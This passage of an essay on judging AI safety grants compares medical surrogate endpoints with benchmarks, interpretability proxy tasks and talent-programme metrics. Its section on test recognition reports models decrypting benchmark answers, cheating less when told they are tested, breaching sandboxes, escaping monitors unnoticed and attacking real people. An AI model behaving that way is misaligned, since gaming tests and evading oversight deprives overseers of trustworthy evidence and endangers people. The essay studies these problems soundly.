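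Suppose past trials suggest that deaths fall by 0.4 percentage points for every one-point improvement in a surrogate, with a margin of error of four points for any new trial. The threshold is then 4 / 0.4, or 10 points. If a new drug improves the surrogate by 12 points, the predicted fall in deaths is 4.8 points, with a range of 0.8 to 8.8. If it improves the surrogate by eight points, the best guess is a fall of 3.2 points, but deaths could rise by up to 0.8 points. A larger trial of the new drug would measure its effect on the surrogate more precisely, but could not remove the uncertainty about how the surrogate relates to deaths.

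*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes how German health authorities assess surrogates. A surrogate passes if the whole confidence interval for its trial-level correlation lies above 0.85, and fails if the whole interval lies below 0.7. If neither is true, the authorities check whether the drug's effect on the surrogate exceeds the surrogate threshold effect.

### How good the surrogates in use are

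Blood pressure is one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite a pooled analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which the more a drug lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. The size of the benefit still varied between classes of drug. Manyara and colleagues also want more evidence before assuming the same benefit from renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys.

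As a contrast, they quote the report of drug trials that aimed to cut patients' parathyroid hormone by at least 30%. The investigators acknowledged that no published data specifically showed clinical benefits from such a cut, and relied on studies in which people with very high levels of the hormone were more likely to die or break bones. The same kind of evidence supported using extra heartbeats as a proxy before the arrhythmia trial.

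Many official surrogates have less support than blood pressure. Joshua Wallach of Emory University led a review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, all from a list that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for drug developers. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) found no pooled analysis of trials for 22 of them. For the other 15, researchers had reported correlations for 59 surrogate-outcome pairs, and only ten pairs had at least one correlation that the review classed as strong. A surrogate without a pooled analysis may still be good, but nobody has published the most important test of it. In cancer, where such studies are more common, Manyara and colleagues cite a review in which 52% of surrogates had a low correlation with survival and 23% had a high one.

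### Approval first, proof later

In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases before a real benefit is proven. The drug must improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) credits the scheme with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a breakthrough treatment for leukaemia.

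Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)* reviewed approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. Companies had confirmed the benefit of 60%, another 26% were still in trials, and the FDA had withdrawn 14%. The record for cancer is somewhat worse. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) covers 46 approvals that had at least five years for their trials. The FDA had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

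Even when the FDA judges a cancer drug's approval confirmed, the drug often hasn't been shown to lengthen lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. Only 20% of the cancer approvals that the FDA judged confirmed between 1992 and 2017 had evidence that the drug lengthened lives.

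Naci and colleagues estimated that the scheme gave about 179,000 older Americans with cancer, all Medicare patients, early access to drugs for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Together, these patients gained some 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain, while 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. Hits-based funders similarly expect a few grants to produce most of the benefit. But Naci and colleagues could identify the most successful approvals only because researchers had eventually collected data on deaths.

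Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. In response, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, mandated progress reports every 180 days, and made withdrawal faster. Delays have continued. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found similar delays in many of the studies that companies owe the FDA after approval.

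The scheme can work as intended, if slowly. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the lung cancer drug Zepzelca in 2020. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the agency withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. Patients had been able to take the drug for six years by then. A separate approval, for Zepzelca with another drug at an earlier stage of treatment, still stands.

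Companies can also use accelerated approval as a second chance for drugs that have failed to show a real benefit. In 2021 the FDA used it for Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that accelerated approval had been used to get around weak evidence on patients' symptoms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies, insurers and other specialists, who said that using accelerated approval as a "salvage option" was one sign that a drug would not win full approval. A grantee that misses its main goal and then proposes an easier measure of success deserves the same suspicion.

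### The economists' surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem with job training and schooling, whose effects on earnings can take decades to appear. In a 2019 paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many short-term results into a "surrogate index". Researchers start with a group of people whose short-term and long-term results they already know, and use it to build a formula that predicts the long-term result from the short-term ones. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new trial:

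Estimated long-term effect = average prediction for the treated group − average prediction for the control group

Several measures can cover more of the ways a programme works than one measure can. A training course might raise later earnings by getting people into work sooner and by getting them better jobs, so an index that covers both will miss less than a measure of either one.

The method needs three assumptions. The trial must assign treatment at random, or nearly so. The short-term results must together capture the whole long-term effect, which is essentially Prentice's second criterion applied to a set of measures. The relationship between short-term and long-term results must be the same in both groups. This assumption would fail if, for example, a recession had changed what a first job was worth.

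Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training programme with nine years of results. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated the programme's average effect over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-term data. In 2023, David Rhys Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang tested the index on nine long-running randomised trials in developing countries. Its estimates tended to be lower than the effects eventually measured in the trials. An index will underestimate a programme's effect if the short-term measures miss some of the ways the programme helps people. Economists could correct for a consistent error of this kind, but only because they had trials in which the long-term effects were already known.

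### What AI safety can use

No AI catastrophe has been observed, so a funder cannot calculate an R² or a threshold effect for alignment test scores, safety frameworks or any other milestone. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks the evidence for a surrogate in three levels, from weakest to strongest: a plausible mechanism, a correlation with the outcome among individuals, and a correlation between treatment effects across trials. AI safety milestones can reach only the first level. The arrhythmia drugs caused deaths despite having evidence at the first two.

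Smaller accidents could partly substitute for catastrophes. With enough developers and incidents, researchers could test statistically whether, for example, developers who allow more outside testing have fewer incidents in which AI agents break into other companies' systems. Applying the result to a catastrophe would be like assuming that renal denervation saves as many lives as blood pressure drugs do. The assumption might be right, but the evidence would come from a different kind of case.

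The diagrams are still useful without outcome data, because a funder can ask about each arrow. For the invented group that designs safety tests for outside auditors, the questions might look like this:

| Question | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Is the milestone on the path to lower risk? | Publishing test results helps only if somebody fixes or delays a dangerous model because of them |
| Could something else explain both? | Cautious developers may run the tests and also build safer models, whether or not the tests help |
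| Could the grant do harm by another route? | Reassuring results might persuade a government to drop stricter rules |
| Does the grant affect the right people? | The developers who agree to outside tests may be those who need them least |
| How will people react to the milestone? | A developer that passes might cut its own testing |
| Does the evidence fit this case? | Tests that worked well on chatbots may miss the dangers of AI agents |

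These questions can reveal a bad milestone but cannot prove that a milestone works. Experts thought the theory behind the arrhythmia drugs was plausible, and even after the trial, its investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

Funders can also test the link between two adjacent steps in the chain when they can observe both. For example, FAR.AI disclosed a fault in Gemini and Google then reduced it, which is one observation of the link between outside testing and a developer's behaviour. A funder could collect many such disclosures and compare how often developers fixed the faults with how often they fixed similar ones that nobody had reported to them. Some links allow a randomised trial. If more officials want to attend a workshop on AI audits than there are places, the organisers could draw lots and later compare what the two groups did. Testing each link separately doesn't test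 the whole chain, as the campaign aimed at cautious developers showed, so funders should follow the same people or companies through as many steps as they can.

The remaining option is to trust a milestone provisionally and set a date to review it. The 2022 reform of accelerated approval is a precedent for arranging the check before relying on the surrogate. A funder that gives the audit group $2 million could also pay an independent researcher to find out what developers do with the test results. The funder and the audit group could agree in advance that the funder will stop counting adoption of the protocol as a success if no developer has changed or delayed a model because of the results by the end of 2028. Through *Project Confirm*, the FDA publishes separate lists of cancer approvals that are awaiting confirmation, confirmed or withdrawn, and a funder could publish similar lists of its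 milestones.

The funder should check a milestone against a result further along the chain. If it judges the protocol by how many more developers adopt it, the check will have the same weakness as the cancer trials that used one surrogate to confirm another.

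## Research results as milestones

The later steps of a research grant's chain are hard to see, and most projects stop looking early. Suppose a funder pays for a new way to catch AI agents that secretly sabotage their users' work. The method has to get through five steps before it lowers the risk:

| Step | What a funder can observe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Result: the method catches sabotage in the team's own tests | A paper, with code and data | The tests may happen to suit the method |
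| Replication: other researchers get the same result | Independent papers, preferably on other models | The replicators may reuse the same flawed tests |
| Use: a developer runs the method on its own models | The reports developers publish with new models, or statements by their staff | Much use is private, and the developer may ignore what the method finds |
| Effect: a deployed model does less damage | Incident records, or a comparison with and without the method | Outsiders can rarely run the comparison |
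| Persistence: the method still works on more capable models | Repeat tests on each new generation | New models may defeat the method, the tests or both |

Measurement usually stops once a project produces its result, partly because the grant ends then too. In a $40 million call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025, Coefficient Giving expected single projects to last between six months and two years. That is long enough to write a paper but often too short to find out whether a developer used the findings.

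Some funded research is used in practice. Coefficient Giving paid for a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, through a call for proposals it opened in November 2023. The British and American AI safety institutes used two of them, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Coefficient Giving could verify this because the institutes published their reports. Their use of the benchmarks is good evidence that government testers wanted them, but a funder would still have to find out whether any score changed a release decision.

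Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has been adopted more widely than almost any other idea from safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, others reproduced it, and the leading developers built their chatbots with it. It visibly changed how deployed models behave. But it also made them much better products, so whether it was a success depends on how one judges faster AI progress, which has long been disputed. In its call, Coefficient also named RLHF as a technique that could fail on more capable systems, which might exploit flaws in the scoring or deceive the people supervising them.

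The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to measure the persistence of one important safeguard, the use of one AI model to monitor another. Such monitors often read the text in which a model reasons through a task. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor can't check reasoning that the model never writes down, so a 2025 paper showing that monitors catch sabotage could be right about the models of 2025 but a poor guide to those of 2027.

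### Papers, citations and adoption

Citations are a slightly better measure than the number of papers, since they show that somebody noticed the work. But they also come from rebuttals and from companies that use a benchmark to advertise a new model. Citations build up slowly too, so a funder deciding on a renewal after 18 months will mostly be counting references from people who already knew the team.

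Adoption by a developer is much stronger evidence that a method is useful, but it can be weak evidence that the grant made a difference. Companies are most eager to adopt methods that also improve their products, and they would often have developed those methods anyway. In a hypothetical example, a technique that makes a chatbot more reliable has a 90% chance of adoption with a grant and 80% without it, while a technique that only catches sabotage has a 25% chance with a grant and 5% without. The grant adds 10 percentage points for the chatbot technique and 20 for the sabotage technique, but a funder who only counts adoptions will prefer the chatbot technique.

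Follow-on funding is the easiest of these signs to obtain, and young research groups rely on it heavily. It is stronger evidence if the later funder decided independently.

### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's early support for Timaeus is one of the better-documented cases. Richardson explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the founders used their first $143,200 to explore developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, including at "phase transitions", when that structure changes abruptly. Evan Hubinger, one of Timaeus's first four backers, had already mentored its leader, Jesse Hoogland, through MATS.

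The grant had the unusually sensible goal of finding out whether the research agenda was viable, so a well-supported "no" would also have been a success. But nobody seems to have settled in advance what "viable" meant or who would decide. Richardson's sense is that the agenda was viable. He cites numerous papers, evidence that the phase transitions exist and matter, a conference, and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also says that his understanding of the research is shallow, and he calls the whole review "low-confidence hot takes". At the time, Manifund was raising money for the programme's next round.

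Most of these achievements belong to the first step, the result. A talk at a developer gives its staff a chance to use an idea, but isn't evidence that they used it. Richardson reports no change to a deployed model, though that would have been a lot to expect from such a small exploratory grant.

The group later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among other support. Richardson thinks it "probable" that Timaeus would have raised this money without Manifund, so the grant's most likely benefits were a start several months earlier and greater financial security. Hoogland agrees that the grant let the team start months sooner, but he is also "pretty sure" that it helped win the later funding, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why.

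If Hoogland is right, the public record of Manifund's grant increased its influence on later funders, which made their decisions less independent and their grants weaker evidence about the research. Suppose a second funder approves a project mainly because it trusts the first funder's judgement, and a third because two others have already paid. The project then has three endorsements, but only one comes from somebody who studied the work.

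An invented calculation shows how much depends on the group's alternatives. Assume that Timaeus had an 80% chance of finding other money six months later and a 20% chance of never starting at all. Assume also that its research is worth the same amount each month for five years. An early start is then worth a tenth of the total, and the grant's share is:

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 28%

About 70% of the credit comes from the unlikely case in which nobody else would have paid. If the chance of that were 5%, the grant's share would fall to 14.5%. The early funders can't observe this chance, but they could have written down an estimate when they made the grant, before anyone knew how well the group would do.

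A head start may be worth more than a tenth if the research would otherwise arrive too late to influence an important model, but it is worth nothing if the agenda never produces useful results.

### Safety scores and general ability

Benchmark scores promise a quicker answer, since anyone with access to a model can run the test. But more capable models do better on almost every test, including many that are meant to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out how much of a safety score was really general ability:

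1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as maths, common sense and medical questions.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it became its capabilities score.
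3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This is a Spearman correlation, where 100% means the same order and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

They repeated the last step with the computing power used in training, in place of the capabilities score. For two common measures of "alignment", the results were:

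| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge marks answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote between answers from two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench looks like one more of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because MT-Bench was compared with a combined score, which contains less noise than a single test and usually correlates better with everything. MT-Bench still resembles a test of general ability, because people prefer the answers of a more capable assistant. Ren and colleagues found that many other safety benchmarks also correlated highly with general ability, and they called presenting improvements in capability as progress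 on safety "safetywashing".

A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark means that the scores would probably have risen without the grant, as developers trained bigger models. What the benchmark measures can still be important, and a funder can partly correct for the correlation. Suppose scores have risen by five points for every unit of capability, and a developer's new model is two units more capable than its last one. If the new model scores 13 points higher, capability accounts for ten of them, and a funded training method could have caused three at most, unless it also made the model more capable. Training the same model with and without the method would be better still, where somebody can afford it.

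Ren and colleagues point out that a safety benchmark can be uncorrelated with capability and still measure nothing useful, so a low correlation isn't enough either. They recommended that the makers of safety benchmarks publish the correlation, which would at least let funders see how closely a benchmark tracks capability.

Funders have since raised some of the same criticisms. Schmidt Sciences describes many current tests as brittle, highly correlated or easy to "train to", and supports projects on benchmark design and on whether test questions have leaked into training data. Coefficient's 2025 call for benchmarks preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general skills like coding. A rising score on these tests indicates that models are becoming more capable of harm, and the grant succeeds if people trust that warning.

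Such benchmarks can also become too easy quickly. By the time of Coefficient's call, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The call cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, as an example of a sufficiently difficult benchmark, although the best score had already risen from under 2% to 25%. Its makers then added a harder tier, on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

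### Proxy tasks in interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, found that their scores could improve without making the work more useful. Many of them built sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into simpler features, and judged a tool largely by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from a small number of features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler classifier did better than such tools at a practical task, spotting harmful requests from users.

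Coefficient had noticed the same weakness across the field. In its technical call, it observed that interpretability had few real-world applications, and that researchers had found few cases where it beat methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. It asked for work on "useful and realistic tasks" and for benchmarks for comparing methods.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the DeepMind team described their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would plan backward from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, then test their work on a proxy task, which they could measure now and which should track progress on the problem.

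*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, provides a good example of such a task. The researchers trained models to know something, such as that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing it. A method scored well if it helped an investigator discover the secret. Because the researchers had planted the secret, they knew the right answer, which AI safety research usually lacks. In most of their tests, the best method was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it, which required no access to the model's internals.

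That result is disappointing for interpretability but a good sign for the proxy task, because it shows that the task can produce results the people who chose it didn't want. There is still a gap like the one in medicine between individual patients and whole trials. A method that finds secrets researchers planted may not find goals a model picked up by accident, and nobody can measure the difference until someone finds a natural case.

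### When models recognise the test

Scores can also improve because models notice that they are taking a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way raises the score without showing that the model is good at searching.

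This is more serious when the test is meant to measure good behaviour. In November 2026 a researcher at Goodhart Labs tested the new Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of "honeypots", tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for the model, against about 30% for the next best, Claude Opus 5.5. A funder who had paid for research on preventing cheating might well have counted that result as a milestone met.

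The researcher then took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did often cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. The work took a few days, the extra line was tested in only one environment, and the author calls the work very tentative.

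Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, sold by Anthropic with fewer safeguards against misuse. Its official results were also much better than those of its predecessor, Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

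UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives this figure, along with sandbox test results that look much worse than Anthropic's. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. When Mythos 5.2 attempted this in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

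The two sandbox results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model strayed, while AISI measured how good it was at escaping when asked. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of AISI's runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. A milestone such as "the next model will break out of sandboxes less often" could therefore be met on one test and missed on the other, so its author would need to specify which test counts.

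The 96% figure is harder to interpret, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does. For Anthropic's own measure, an investigator looks at the model's internal activity and an AI judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. By that measure, it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can work out how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use.

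In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six of the models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A poor score may therefore also be misleading if the model has misunderstood what the testers wanted.

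Bad behaviour in a test still deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

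Testers can't make good results reliable by discarding the runs in which the model raised the possibility of an evaluation. At AISI's rate, that would leave only 40 of 1,000 runs. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those 40 runs without writing that down.

Chinese models have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months. A funder who sets a test score as a three-year milestone should expect the score to mean something different by the time the grant ends.

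### What funders ask to see

In their calls for proposals, funders now ask for better tests, but seldom for proof that anyone used the results. Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that measure what they are supposed to (construct validity) and whose results predict behaviour elsewhere (predictive validity). It also wants evidence standards for when a result justifies a real-world decision, and safety methods that won't become obsolete as AI changes. One project it supports looks in reasoning models for the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people act differently when watched. Schmidt Sciences' aims cover the first and last steps of the chain quite well, but none of its stated goals depends on a developer adopting the work.

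Coefficient's 2025 calls were more detailed. The technical call listed 21 research areas, with stars on the favourites, such as experiments on models that fake good behaviour during training. It described two dangers that the research should address, near-human-level agents with unwanted goals and systems far beyond human ability, and warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to one of them. The benchmark call set five requirements:

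- relevance to a global catastrophe
- a focus on AI agents
- construct validity
- enough difficulty that a high score would be unambiguous evidence of serious risk
- good scientific practice, such as keeping some questions private and checking whether models do better on the public ones

These are standards for good research, and a project could meet them all without affecting any AI developer. The funder and the grantee still have to agree on an event further along the chain. For the hypothetical sabotage detector, the event might be that by the end of 2028 a leading developer publishes the method's detection rates in tests and in monitored real use, for a model released after the paper, and the two rates are within ten percentage points of each other. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use for its own models, so the comparison is feasible, but only a developer has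 the data. The deadline would also fall after a typical two-year grant ends, so the follow-up would need its own budget.

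## Talent programmes and career changes as milestones

A training grant takes even longer to assess than a research grant, because the funder is paying for people who may do useful research later. Applicants are meant to become participants, then take jobs in the field and do useful work, which lowers the risk if the theory is right. Berger and Oehlsen defend these grants by noting that AI safety has far fewer trained people than an established field such as climate science, and has to find them "on a deadline".

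MATS publishes more figures along this chain than most programmes. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for an initial 12 weeks. The first two rows below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the next two from what MATS told applicants for summer 2026. A separate MATS announcement specifies which alumni the 80% covers.

| Step | MATS's figure | What it leaves open |
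|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 | How many would have found another way in |
| Participants | 126 of them (5.7%) received offers | Whether these were the people MATS could help most |
| Jobs | About 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security | Whether they needed MATS, and who would have had the job otherwise |
| Useful work | 446 fellows have co-authored over 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations | Whether anyone used the results |
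| Lower risk | None | |

### What the alumni figures measure

A 2024 alumni report from MATS shows how a figure like that 80% comes about. MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS found that 78% of respondents were in the field, with 49% describing their current work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% as "conducting alignment research independently". Respondents picked their own category, and those on safety teams at AI companies generally picked the first. The second could describe either a well-funded project or a gap between jobs.

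A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were in the field. If none of the non-respondents were in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. MATS said it was also tracing alumni through public information, which should remove most of this uncertainty.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, and MATS advises treating its results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only determine which of two equally good candidates gets a job. It also saves the employer some effort in choosing.

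Publications raise a similar problem. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS reported that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those answers can express very different likelihoods, since "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance.

In September 2026, MATS advertised for an analyst to measure its results. The job advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst is meant to estimate what one more fellow or mentor adds beyond what would have happened anyway.

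### Who would have entered anyway

A programme that picks the strongest 6% of applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for their surveys. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates it had counted.

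Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap remedy called a regression discontinuity design. Most programmes score their applicants, so a researcher can compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it. If the two groups were about equally promising, the programme probably caused any later difference between them. The researcher could check, mostly through public profiles, who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later.

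Selection for talent programmes seems noisy. In MATS (2026), fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. However, MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, and the test might look more useful if rejected applicants could be rated too.

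One cohort is too small to show whether a talent programme increases the number of people who end up in the field. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose 60% of those 63 end up in the field without MATS, compared with 75% of the 63 weakest applicants who got offers. The gap is 15 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 16, so the programme might have had no effect. Pooling four such cohorts would halve the margin. Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Some of the comparison group will therefore become fellows a year later, and a study that ignores this will tend to underestimate the programme's effect.

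In a near-miss study, the effects of prestige can also look like the effects of skill. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt used this design to study Dutch grants for young scientists. Applicants just above the cutoff won more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, although reviewers had scored them almost the same. If MATS fellows got more jobs than near-misses, the reason might be that employers trust the MATS name.

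Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, objected in the discussion under the audit that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers sooner, so for many fellows the right measure is how much time they saved. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also opposed admitting fellows by lottery, because the mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they teach. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not need a lottery, and that time to a first job is easy to compare between the two groups.

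A harder objection came from someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. They argued that in a typical group of 15, the best three often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of people near the cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. That is probably true of most of them, but Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the AI testing group he founded, would not exist without MATS. One such case could be worth more than all the fellows near the cutoff combined, but the only evidence that the programme made the difference is the founder's own judgement.

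Several funders can also use founders' testimony to claim the same success. MATS lists Timaeus among its alumni's organisations, and Jesse Hoogland credits the programme with bringing Timaeus's research agenda forward by probably more than a year. He also credits Manifund's grant with letting the team start months sooner. Both statements can be true, but a donor who adds up each funder's successes will count Timaeus at least twice. The same happens with individuals who do several fellowships, because each programme can report the same job as its own placement. In Chris Clay's dataset of 647 alumni records from nine fellowships, about 21% had done more than one.

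Better evidence may exist privately. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good also intends to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Training grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund gave many people money to study or retrain on their own. A reader asked what share of them were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public answer, but said quick internal checks suggested the grants often sped up recipients' progress. It was planning retrospective evaluations, preferably with outside groups. It also said it had made such grants in large numbers for only a few years, although the earliest dated from 2019.

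The fund did report on individual cases. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe one, a grant of $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford. The fund's managers compared him with the weakest MATS graduates they would still fund, and judged him better at finding his own direction. He published several papers and was admitted to four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He also graduated a term early, so he did not need all the money.

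This grant succeeded by any count of placements. But Mukobi had already led Stanford's AI alignment group, and he said the money let him do research instead of part-time jobs. The grant probably bought extra research time from someone who was entering the field anyway. That could easily be worth $40,680, though the effect is much smaller than creating a new researcher.

### Plan changes and research years

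Counting people gives equal weight to a future research director and a half-interested student. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours ran into this problem early. Its first main measure was the "significant plan change". *New definition of a significant plan change* counts one whenever someone tells the charity that it caused them to change their intended career in a way they think will do more good. The charity's impact was then the number of changes multiplied by their average value. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) reports 453 changes by the end of 2015.

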